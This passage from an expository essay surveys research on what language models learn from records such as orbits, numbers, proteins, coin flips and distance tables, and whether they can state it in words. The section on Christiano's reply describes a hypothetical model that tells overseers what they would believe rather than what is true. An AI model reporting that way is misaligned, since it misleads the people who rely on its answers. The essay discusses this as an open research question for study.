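$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the missing part 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to undo the damage. Cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped far more than making the embeddings larger.

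Liu and colleagues also tried giving a model the coordinates as plain numbers. This keeps nearby positions close together in the model's input, but when the model continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best token-based model at every dataset size they tried.

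Even then, the model did not represent forces accurately. What it represented depended on how many past positions it could see. The table gives the $R^2$ for reading each quantity from the model's activations:

| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long view, the model can work out which ellipse the planet is following and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. With two positions it has too little of the curve to do this reliably. For a short interval $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

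$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A model that sees only two positions needs something close to this last term.

The model with the long context fits ellipses and predicted better, so a developer who cared only about the loss would choose it. Liu and colleagues chose the short context because they already knew that it was enough for Newton's equation. Their sun also always had the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues the sun's mass varied, and a model would need at least a third position to infer it. The result shows that a transformer can represent forces when someone designs the task to require them, but not that ordinary training on orbits would produce this representation.

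Other work on orbits fits this pattern. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) notes that the law of gravity can be recovered when the network's design already represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a model of simulated orbits whose internal frequencies scale as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. This scaling accurately describes a regularity in the readings, but not the force that explains it.

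As with the agents in the household-chores game, a system can do well at a task while predicting poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to predict a simulated environment and act in it, for example by balancing a pole on a cart. Some did well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers made one system, TD-MPC2, plan with its predictions alone, the versions that learned from images did much worse at two of the three tasks, because other parts of the system had been compensating for the bad predictions.

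Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses is still true, and nobody had written down the shape of each simulated orbit. Training on records pushed these models toward truths no author held. But as with Othello, it pushed them mainly toward whatever helps predict what comes next, which need not include the law that explains all the readings.

### Numbers in ordinary text

Language models also read numbers as tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. In models with these longer tokens, "412" is as unrelated to "413" as to "7" at the start of training. If language models had the same trouble as the orbit model, they would have difficulty learning even that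 3.2 °C is close to 3.3 °C.

The problem largely disappears for short whole numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, examined the embeddings of the tokens from 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Earlier probes fitted a straight line from small numbers to large ones and recovered values only roughly. Kadlčík's team used a probe based on waves. For instance, a wave that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit, and combining several waves of different lengths identifies the number. The probe recovered the exact value almost every time in nearly all the models, including for numbers it had not seen during fitting. It failed completely on shuffled embeddings, as a sound probe should.

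The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings mostly lack the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it must represent numbers in some other way. In a small Llama 3 model, the probe misread just four tokens (0, 4, 977 and 999). When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those tokens' embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests the model uses the pattern, although four tokens are a small sample.

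The rule that Liu and colleagues found may help explain the difference from the orbit model. A language model has a thousand of these number tokens, while the orbit model had 7,000 bins per coordinate, and it trains on them across trillions of tokens of dates, prices and scores. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learned to add six-digit numbers with one of two tokenizers. Wave patterns developed in the model that received the numbers in groups of three digits but not in the one that received most numbers as a single token, presumably because it met each of the hundreds of thousands of tokens too rarely.

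Longer numbers and decimals remain a problem, because the loss does not depend on how far off a guess is. Suppose the ward's log contains a count of 20, and two models each give "20" a probability of 0.1. Both have the same loss on that line, even if one spreads the rest of its probability over counts near 20 and the other over counts such as 3 and 87. The first model does better only over many nights, because most other counts also fall near 20. A model can therefore learn what numbers mean from many records, but not from a single line.

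In *MoMaTune*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how an ordinary model responds to changes in different digits of a measurement. They changed single digits in measurements from a particle-physics experiment and recorded how far each change moved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's representation of the record. In 0.4271, raising the first decimal digit by one changes the value a thousand times as much as raising the fourth, but the larger change moved the representation only 2.08 times as far. After the researchers trained the model to predict the next token in such records, the ratio rose to 17.82. It need not reach a thousand, but the model had become far more sensitive to the digits that most affect the value.

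The same training taught the model how measurements depend on one another. Lyu and colleagues hid one value in each record and had the model fill it in, scoring it mainly on whether its answer was within 10% of the true value. Across eight datasets, the original model scored 0.106, worse than the 0.212 from always giving the column's median. After training on the records, it scored 0.401. Many of the relationships it learned, such as those between nutrients in food, will be familiar to specialists, but the model learned things from measurements alone, without explanations, that it had not learned from ordinary pretraining.

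### Protein and genome models

A protein language model trains on millions of amino acid sequences, typically by predicting amino acids that the developers have hidden. Evolution determined these sequences, and laboratory machines read them or the DNA that encodes them. Few people have an opinion about which amino acid occupies a particular position in a bacterial protein, so the training data is close to a corpus made only of records.

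These models learn something about the shapes of proteins, although the sequences don't describe shapes. A protein is a folded chain, so amino acids far apart in the sequence can touch. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, describes a study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other positions in its input. In some parts of one model, up to 63% of the strongest links joined amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. This result, like an accurate probe of the Othello board, does not show that the model relies on the information.

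In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to analyze a protein model called ESM-2. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found up to 2,548 features in one layer that matched a label in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins described by experts. Single neurons gave at most 46 matches per layer, and a version of ESM-2 with scrambled parameters gave none.

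Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot, but a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. Since InterPro already listed it, this was not a truth that no author holds. A better candidate for such a truth comes from another feature, which points to places where certain bacterial enzymes may bind sugar molecules. No database label covers those sites, and Simon and Zou say that confirming them would take further work.

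Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search. They found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, which classifies proteins by shape. They also matched at least 8,077 undescribed proteins, known only from DNA collected in the environment, to proteins whose structure or function researchers had already studied. The matches are based on similar shapes, so they justify running experiments but don't prove what the proteins do.

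Protein models may also learn patterns without learning the laws behind them, much as Kepler described planetary orbits without Newton's law of gravity. Simon and Zou cite evidence that these models mostly store which amino acids tend to change together during evolution, and do not learn the physics of folding. Those patterns would be enough to predict many hidden amino acids well.

Genome models apply the same approach to DNA. Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, trained on over 128,000 genomes containing more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Its developers reported a feature that responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. In an independent test described in *LAMBDA*, the feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong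 places in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636, slightly below the 0.680 of a classifier that other researchers had trained on Evo 2's activations. So the model had learned to recognise prophages without labels, but less reliably than the best examples suggested.

#### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

One medical example is Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, written with the company Prima Mente. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it, then used it to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. They trained the classifier on data from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

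Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most, since earlier studies had linked them to Alzheimer's. Goodfire found no earlier work that had systematically tested fragment length as a sign of the disease. The team then built a much simpler classifier that used only lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The scores use the same measure as the Facebook study of depression, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

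| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment lengths | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical marks | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people in the test, the intervals overlap too much to establish that lengths work better than chemical marks. Goodfire also warns that length might reflect some other difference between the groups rather than the disease. However, the combined classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it wasn't simply detecting any brain disease.

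Pleiades learned to represent fragment length during pretraining, but the link with Alzheimer's came from the diagnoses used to train the classifier. People then had to find the important features, recognise what they measured, and choose sensible cut-offs based on how cells package DNA. Fragment length is easy to measure without a model. Pleiades was useful because it identified fragment length among the very large number of things researchers could have tested.

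Interpreting the features takes human work in most of these studies. Simon and Zou had Claude write descriptions of 1,200 features, and its predictions from those descriptions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the features' activity on other proteins. But Claude was given Swiss-Prot's information about the proteins, which is authored text. When a useful feature matches no known function, Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat it as a hypothesis and provide tools to help people interpret it. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that point to amino acids which may help small antibodies withstand heat, some of them not previously described. It reports that interpreting such features still depends heavily on experts.

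### Results reported in papers

Most scientific measurements in a general language model's training data come from papers, where researchers have chosen, summarised and explained them. *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of what models learn from such text. BrainBench pairs abstracts of recent neuroscience papers with copies that have the same background and methods but different results. For example, activity in a brain region might fall instead of rise. The version to which a model assigned a higher probability counted as its choice. Models chose the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

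The papers might have been in the models' training data. To check, Luo and colleagues compared how predictable each abstract was to a model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorised text is much more predictable than its compressibility suggests, and they found no sign of memorisation. In later work, they trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers alone, and it matched the experts.

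The source of the models' advantage is less clear. They were trained on far more papers than any neuroscientist has read, so they could have pooled many researchers' conclusions without learning much from the measurements. Researchers also knew their results when they wrote the background section of each abstract, and may have framed it to lead up to those results. A model could do well by recognizing this framing, even if it had learned little about the brain.

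*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems. In it, a model read descriptions of two research ideas and had to predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. All the test papers appeared after the base model's training data ended. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even with related papers to read. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs with known outcomes, and able to look up papers, was right 77% of the time. On the language-processing questions that human experts also answered, it scored 64% and the experts scored 49%. The comparison between the two models suggests that reading what researchers had written was not enough, and that training on experimental results accounted for much of the gain. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the question format, however, and the models differ in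 other ways.

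## Whether knowledge learned from records can be stated in words

GPT-4.1 could tell which of two research ideas would do better because its extra training consisted of such questions with their answers. Most records don't come with questions, so a model can learn from a maternity ward's log that full moons make no difference to births and still say that they do when asked. The loss on the log doesn't depend on whether the model can use those figures in a conversation.

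### From a column of figures to a sentence

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of statistics, asks people what share of the world's waste North America generates. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, by Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, gives the right answer as about 14% and the other options as 28% and 42%. Suppose a training corpus contains a table of every country's waste in tonnes and many essays whose writers believe the share is 42%.

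A model would have to do three things before the table could correct its answer. It would have to combine the rows, because predicting them one at a time requires a rough idea of how much waste each country produces, but not the total for a continent or the world. It would have to connect the words of the question to what it had learned from figures under a heading such as `waste_t`. It would also have to give the result instead of 42%, even though 42% is the more probable continuation in an essay.

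Only training pages that contain both records and statements about them encourage a model to put what it learns from records into words. If a report prints a table and then gives North America's share as 14%, a model that can work out the share from the table will predict the sentence better. Statistical bulletins, scientific papers and match reports all describe records in words, so a language model gets plenty of practice at this, but only with facts that somebody has already noticed.

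### Burns's hypothesis

In 2022 the AI researcher Collin Burns imagined a future model that could predict news articles from their dates, including articles published after its training. Such a model would contain a lot of information about the world that people don't have. But its output would still predict what people write, and nobody knew how to recover what the model represented internally as true.

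Burns hypothesised that the model would represent internally whether a sentence was true, even when no person knew, or that developers could easily make it do so by changing the prompt or the training. He put the probability at 75 to 80%, most of which depended on developers making such changes.

Burns reached the hypothesis by considering a list of questions that the model can answer and people can't, each followed by its true answer. He expected a good predictor to continue the pattern and answer the next question correctly. To do that, the model would have to track whether the text so far was true, because the speaker's truthfulness helps to predict what comes next. Models already track the sentiment of a text for the same reason.

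A short list could be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model starts by assigning a probability of one in a million to a truthful writer, who gets such questions right 95% of the time. It assigns the remaining probability to a writer who shares the popular errors and is right 5% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds on the truthful writer by 19, so after five correct answers the odds are about 2.5 to one in that writer's favour.

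The calculation works only if the model initially assigns some probability to such a writer, and no human author fits the description. A log comes closest, because each line records the answer to a question that perhaps nobody could have answered, such as how many babies were born on a certain night. A model that predicts logs well already does what Burns's first step requires in the format of a log, but it is less certain that it would do so in sentences.

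Burns had two serious worries about the hypothesis. The first was that the knowledge might have no connection to language. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess better than any person, has concepts of some kind, but none is attached to a word. The second was that a model trained to predict human text would also represent what a human would say, and a researcher looking for the truth inside the model might find that representation instead. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only what a human would say.

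#### A search that could find either one

With three colleagues, Burns had just published a method for finding such a representation without telling it which sentences were true. The method, Contrast-Consistent Search, fits a probe to a model's activations for a claim and for its denial. If the probe gives the claim probability $p^+$ and the denial $p^-$, the method minimises

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

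The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. On average, the method beat asking the model directly by about 4%. According to a later review on the forum where Burns explained the method, the results were somewhat overstated and the original method was not very promising.

A probe that tracked popular opinion might give 0.9 to the claim that North America generates 42% of the world's waste and 0.1 to its denial, while a probe that tracked the truth might give 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a penalty of 0.01. Consistency cannot separate them, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other.

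Burns suggested a way to distinguish a model's representation of human opinion from its representation of its own view. On questions too hard for people, the representation of human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the model's own should be confident. This test doesn't work on popular misconceptions, because people are confident about them. Researchers would have to identify the model's own representation on the hard questions and then apply it to the misconceptions, which would work only if the model used the same representation for both.

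#### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano agreed with most of this, but thought the outcome depended on simplicity. A model trained to answer questions that people can check could learn to report what is true. It could also learn to use everything it knows to give whatever answer minimises the loss, which on some questions means the answer a person would believe. The two policies give different answers exactly where people are ignorant or wrong. They agree on all the training questions, so training will tend to produce whichever is simpler.

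Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler, at least for some time after models passed human level. He called testing this a key priority. But he saw much less reason to expect a model to represent claims simply if they were about things it understood and people did not.

He worried most about the lack of a connection to language. He wanted to know whether methods like Burns's would work on models that play Go, which have not trained on true sentences written by people. If they did, that would suggest that truth is easy to find in a network's activations in general. If they worked only on language models, the reason might be that those models had so many written truths to copy. Knowledge learned from a log that nobody has read falls between the Go model's knowledge and knowledge that people have written down, because the model has trained on no sentences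 that state it but on many about similar things.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can state in words what it infers from scattered readings. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each gave the distance or compass direction between one of five places and another city. The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but the examples identified them only by labels such as "City 50337".

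The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't identify a place from nearby cities. A program calculated each distance, added a random error of up to 200 kilometres either way and rounded the result to the nearest 100 kilometres. Each place had 5,045 examples. Of these, 5,000 came from combining 500 known cities with two kinds of question and five phrasings, and the other 45 came from comparisons among the five unnamed places.

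If we know only that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a circle thousands of kilometres across. A second distance narrows this to the two points where two circles cross, and a third is enough to tell which point is right. With all 500 distances, the random errors would largely cancel, and a surveyor could place the city to within ten or twenty kilometres.

After training, GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new faraway cities with a typical error of 283 kilometres. When asked which city a label stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It had not seen such questions during fine-tuning and did not write out any reasoning. When it had to pick a local dish from five, with the other four from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did better on both kinds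 of question.

The model probably identified the cities during training rather than when it was asked. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it did no better than their baseline.

This is good evidence that a model can state in words what it has learned from records, but the conditions were favourable. Every example began with a note that the labels stood for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. The model had also already learned about Paris, including roughly how far it is from other places. It had to identify a known city from new readings, which is easier than describing a place that no text had mentioned.

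Prior knowledge could also lead the model to a wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 concluded that it was Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to other cities in Turkey. The two cities are about 350 kilometres apart, so the distances easily distinguished them. But people write far more about Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose large, famous cities for the main experiment. A popular error might be hard to correct for the same reason.

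#### Functions

In another task, the same team gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs. Each example contained only one input and one output, so it might show that a function turns 19 into 6. Afterwards, the model could often write a correct definition, such as "divide by 3 and round down". It could also work out an input from an output, and define functions with unusual constants, such as $x+883$, which probably didn't appear often in its pretraining data.

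The model defined $x-1$ correctly about 65% of the time but essentially never defined $x+5$ correctly. It tended to write $x+1$, $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead, so its definitions captured that the function added a small number but not which number. Functions with two steps, such as $3x+2$, were also hard for it to define.

A further experiment removed the function names. Each example showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, and nothing indicated that there were two functions or which one was in use. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked which functions had produced the data, they did poorly, though better than the baseline. This version is closer to ordinary training data, where the evidence for a hidden fact is not grouped under a label.

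#### Coins

The coin experiment most resembles the ward's log, because the answer cannot be learned from any single record. Each example reported one flip of one of four coins. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half the training runs and 80% of the time in the rest. Distinguishing a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 flips.

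GPT-4 could say which coins were biased and in which direction. GPT-3.5 could often tell the direction but failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones. Asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model leaned toward 80%. But models trained on the 80% coins leaned further, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to tell which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. So the flips had affected what the models said about the coins, but their answers were often wrong.

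The models also learned the wrong frequencies. For a coin with an 80% chance of heads they predicted heads about 97% of the time, and for a 70% coin about 82%. Predicting 97% for the 80% coin gives an average loss of 0.73 nats per flip. Predicting 80% would give 0.50, and treating the coin as fair would give 0.69, so for this coin the models did worse than if they had ignored the bias.

Treutlein and colleagues could not explain this, but they suspected either the earlier training that made these models into chatbots or some undisclosed part of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the argument from the loss, because records push a model toward the true frequency only when training minimises the loss on them.

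### What later experiments found

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts spread over the training data, none of which are in the prompt. The model hardly did this on either task when the researchers fine-tuned all its layers, but when they fine-tuned a single layer, it could identify the function $3x+2$ and had some success with Tokyo. They think training one layer works better because it prevents the model from fitting the examples too closely.

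They then found that in most cases the training had the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. When they trained such a vector directly and added it only where the label appeared, the model answered questions about the label at least as well as after the original training. Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, which it uses to answer all sorts of questions, and training makes the label activate it.

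If this is right, a model can put into words what it learns from records when it already has a concept for the answer. "North America generates 14% of the world's waste" meets this condition because it uses only familiar concepts, even if no sentence in the corpus combines them. A law like the one the orbit models failed to learn would be harder to put into words if no author had ever formulated it. The explanation is also tentative, because the vectors looked quite unlike the difference between the model's activations for a label and for the real name, and retraining from a different starting point produced a different vector.

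Gemma 3 12B is far smaller than the best models of late 2026, so its failures are weak evidence of what those models can do. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that the ability improves with scale.

Other experiments have found that models can describe their own training. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and found that it then described its own code as insecure. Wang and colleagues describe similar results for models trained to prefer risky choices. In these cases the hidden fact is about the model's own behaviour, which may be easier for the model to report than a fact about the world.

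### Where statistics and popular belief disagree

People's answers to Gapminder's questions show what a corpus of ordinary opinion would teach. In 2020, Gapminder asked people in four Nordic countries 18 questions with three options each. On average, they got fewer than the six right answers expected from guessing. About 5% got every question wrong, which would happen to only about one guesser in 1,500. Scattered mistakes can't produce such scores. Gapminder attributes them to systematic misconceptions, probably caused by similar, overdramatic media images. Its twelve-question survey in 2017 had similar results, but Gapminder left out a thirteenth question, on what climate experts forecast, because 87% of people got it right.

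Gapminder later gave chatbots 365 questions of this kind. Zheng and colleagues asked each question in 108 ways, for 39,420 answers per model, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade them. The chatbots tested at the start of 2025 far outperformed people but still had some misconceptions, according to *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide from the school WAB. So chatbots mostly give the official figure when official statistics and common opinion disagree.

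The chatbots need not have learned the right answers from tables. Gapminder has publicised those answers for years, and UN reports and newspaper articles state many of them in sentences. A model that followed the better-informed writers would get the same scores. Developers also train chatbots to answer accurately, so the results don't show how well a model would score after pretraining alone.

A model can also have learned both answers. When Zheng and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a figure on North America's waste to put on a museum poster, it chose 42%. When they asked it to explain step by step how it reached its conclusion, it chose 14%. A model that predicts different figures for different kinds of text would behave like this, but it may also have chosen 42% because a poster called for a more striking number.

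#### Official statistics in more detail

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models on less publicised facts. They took ten large collections of US data on subjects such as health, work, crime and spending, and asked questions like whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. A model that knew the statistics and used them would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" in the true proportions. The score for each task was

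$$S=100\times\max\left(1-\frac{D}{D_0},\,0\right),$$

where $D$ is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and $D_0$ is the gap for an uninformed guess.

Suppose the true rate is 20%. Guessing "always no" is off by 20 percentage points, so a model that estimates 40% scores zero and one that estimates 25% scores 75. The best models averaged 22 on questions that broke a statistic down by one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on questions that used several. In this example, a score of 22 would mean an estimate of about 36%.

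Models did best on four of the ten collections, and for three of those the exact tables are on the web. For the rest, someone would mostly have to calculate the rates from survey responses. This suggests that the models were recalling published tables rather than working out rates from many individual records. But training corpora may contain few individual survey responses, so the result can't show what a model would learn from many of them.

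Most of the models in this test were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, much less capable than the best models of 2026. The method can also underrate a chatbot, whose probabilities may be too extreme even when its knowledge is sound, as with the coins. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT generate a simulated US population. It included too many Black people and too many with higher education, even when the model could state the correct figures. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that a model failed to use a statistic it could have stated.

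#### Predicting the misconception itself

Models can also predict what people wrongly believe. Most people support climate action but underestimate how many others do. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) compared four models' predictions with surveys from 125 countries that asked people how many of their compatriots would contribute money. The predictions were off by about five percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.77 with the survey data. They were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries. The models reproduced the underestimate, and controlled tests suggested that they inferred it without relying on memorised values.

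That supports Burns's worry about "what a human would say". A model that can predict a misconception this well must represent it somehow, and can answer with it when the wording of a question suggests that a typical person is speaking.

None of these studies isolates the effect of records. Researchers could do this by adding a common false claim to the city experiment. They would invent a country, train a model on thousands of individual readings that imply one rate and many essays that assert another, and then ask the model for the rate. Varying the ratio of readings to essays would show how many readings it takes to outweigh an essay.

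### Maps made from single answers

People don't hold opinions about coastlines that conflict with the record. In 2025 a blogger called henry published *How does a blind model see the earth*, a set of maps drawn from language models' answers. henry asked whether each of about 16,200 points, spaced every two degrees of latitude and longitude, was over land or water. The shade of each pixel showed the probability of "Land". Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, explains that when a model's provider didn't reveal probabilities, henry usually asked four times and counted the answers.

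The maps became more detailed as models grew. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answered "Land" for every location. The 7-billion-parameter model's map had smooth blobs roughly where America, Oceania and the Old World should be. Larger models separated Africa and South America.

Several commenters suggested that the models had learned from lists of coordinates, such as those in Wikipedia and geographical databases. Henry could not be sure what the training data contained, but pointed out that memorised places would appear as spikes of land around towns. The land instead appeared as smooth blobs, which implies that even the smaller models had filled in the gaps between the points in their training data. A model can therefore answer correctly in words when asked about an empty stretch of the Sahara, even if no page mentions that exact spot.

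Filling gaps is easier for a model than calculating. A commenter tried the same procedure on the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape defined by a short formula. GPT-4o could presumably have stated the formula, but without space to write out the calculation it produced little more than vertical bars in roughly the right places.

Prompts that give only coordinates can also fail to elicit what a model knows. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and Mai (2023) got poor answers when they asked models for the population density at a given latitude and longitude. After they added map information to the prompt and fine-tuned the models, the predictions matched or beat published ones based on satellite images. The fine-tuning supplied some true densities, but the models needed few examples, which suggests that much of the knowledge was already there. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) reports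 that models that had not been fine-tuned rarely gave any answer to the same prompts, which needed more context before the answers could be compared with government figures.

### Learning whom to trust

Records might also correct a model's statements indirectly, by showing which writers are reliable. Suppose one writer in ten is careful and right 95% of the time, while the others are right 60% of the time. A new claim by an unknown writer is then 64% likely to be true. If ten of a writer's claims can be compared with records and all ten agree, the chance that the writer is careful rises from 10% to 92%, and the chance that the next claim is true rises from 64% to 92%. The writer's other claims would then deserve more weight, including those on subjects without records.

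*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training produces something like this. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that stated whom an alias stood for and on separate questions and answers about facts such as the occupation of the person behind it.

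Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, and those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might name Socrates when the answers about that alias fit Cleopatra. The questions and answers served as records here, because they gave the model evidence of which tag marked reliable definitions.

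The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The definitions were all correct, and the model predicted them equally well whichever tag they had. Yet it later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definitions had the tag that had been reliable in the first round of training, although nothing in the second round rewarded treating the tags differently.

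The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions and appeared in several other model families. It first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. The cause is unclear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence that, after the first round, a training step on a reliable definition also tends to improve the answers that fit it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead describes the model as inferring the reliability of a source as the best explanation of what it has seen.

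When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the other results. They could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained on everything at once. Word order also mattered, and on the direct question the effect disappeared unless the person's name came last in the definition.

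The idea that a few records could correct much authored text has only modest support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data, and list a test on real training data as future work. Web pages seldom carry as clear a sign of reliability as a tag that appears only on true statements or only on false ones. Learning to trust careful writers also can't correct an error they share. For example, in 1950 the most reliable biologists would have said that human cells have 48 chromosomes.

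A model could become less accurate if it relies on a source's general reliability even where that source is wrong. In one version of the experiment, definitions with the reliable tag were correct for 95% of aliases, and definitions with the other tag were wrong for 95%. The model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though its training data included questions and answers that showed which definitions were true. Similarly, if a writer is accurate about football scores and the weather, a model could absorb the writer's claims about medicine even when the records contradict them.
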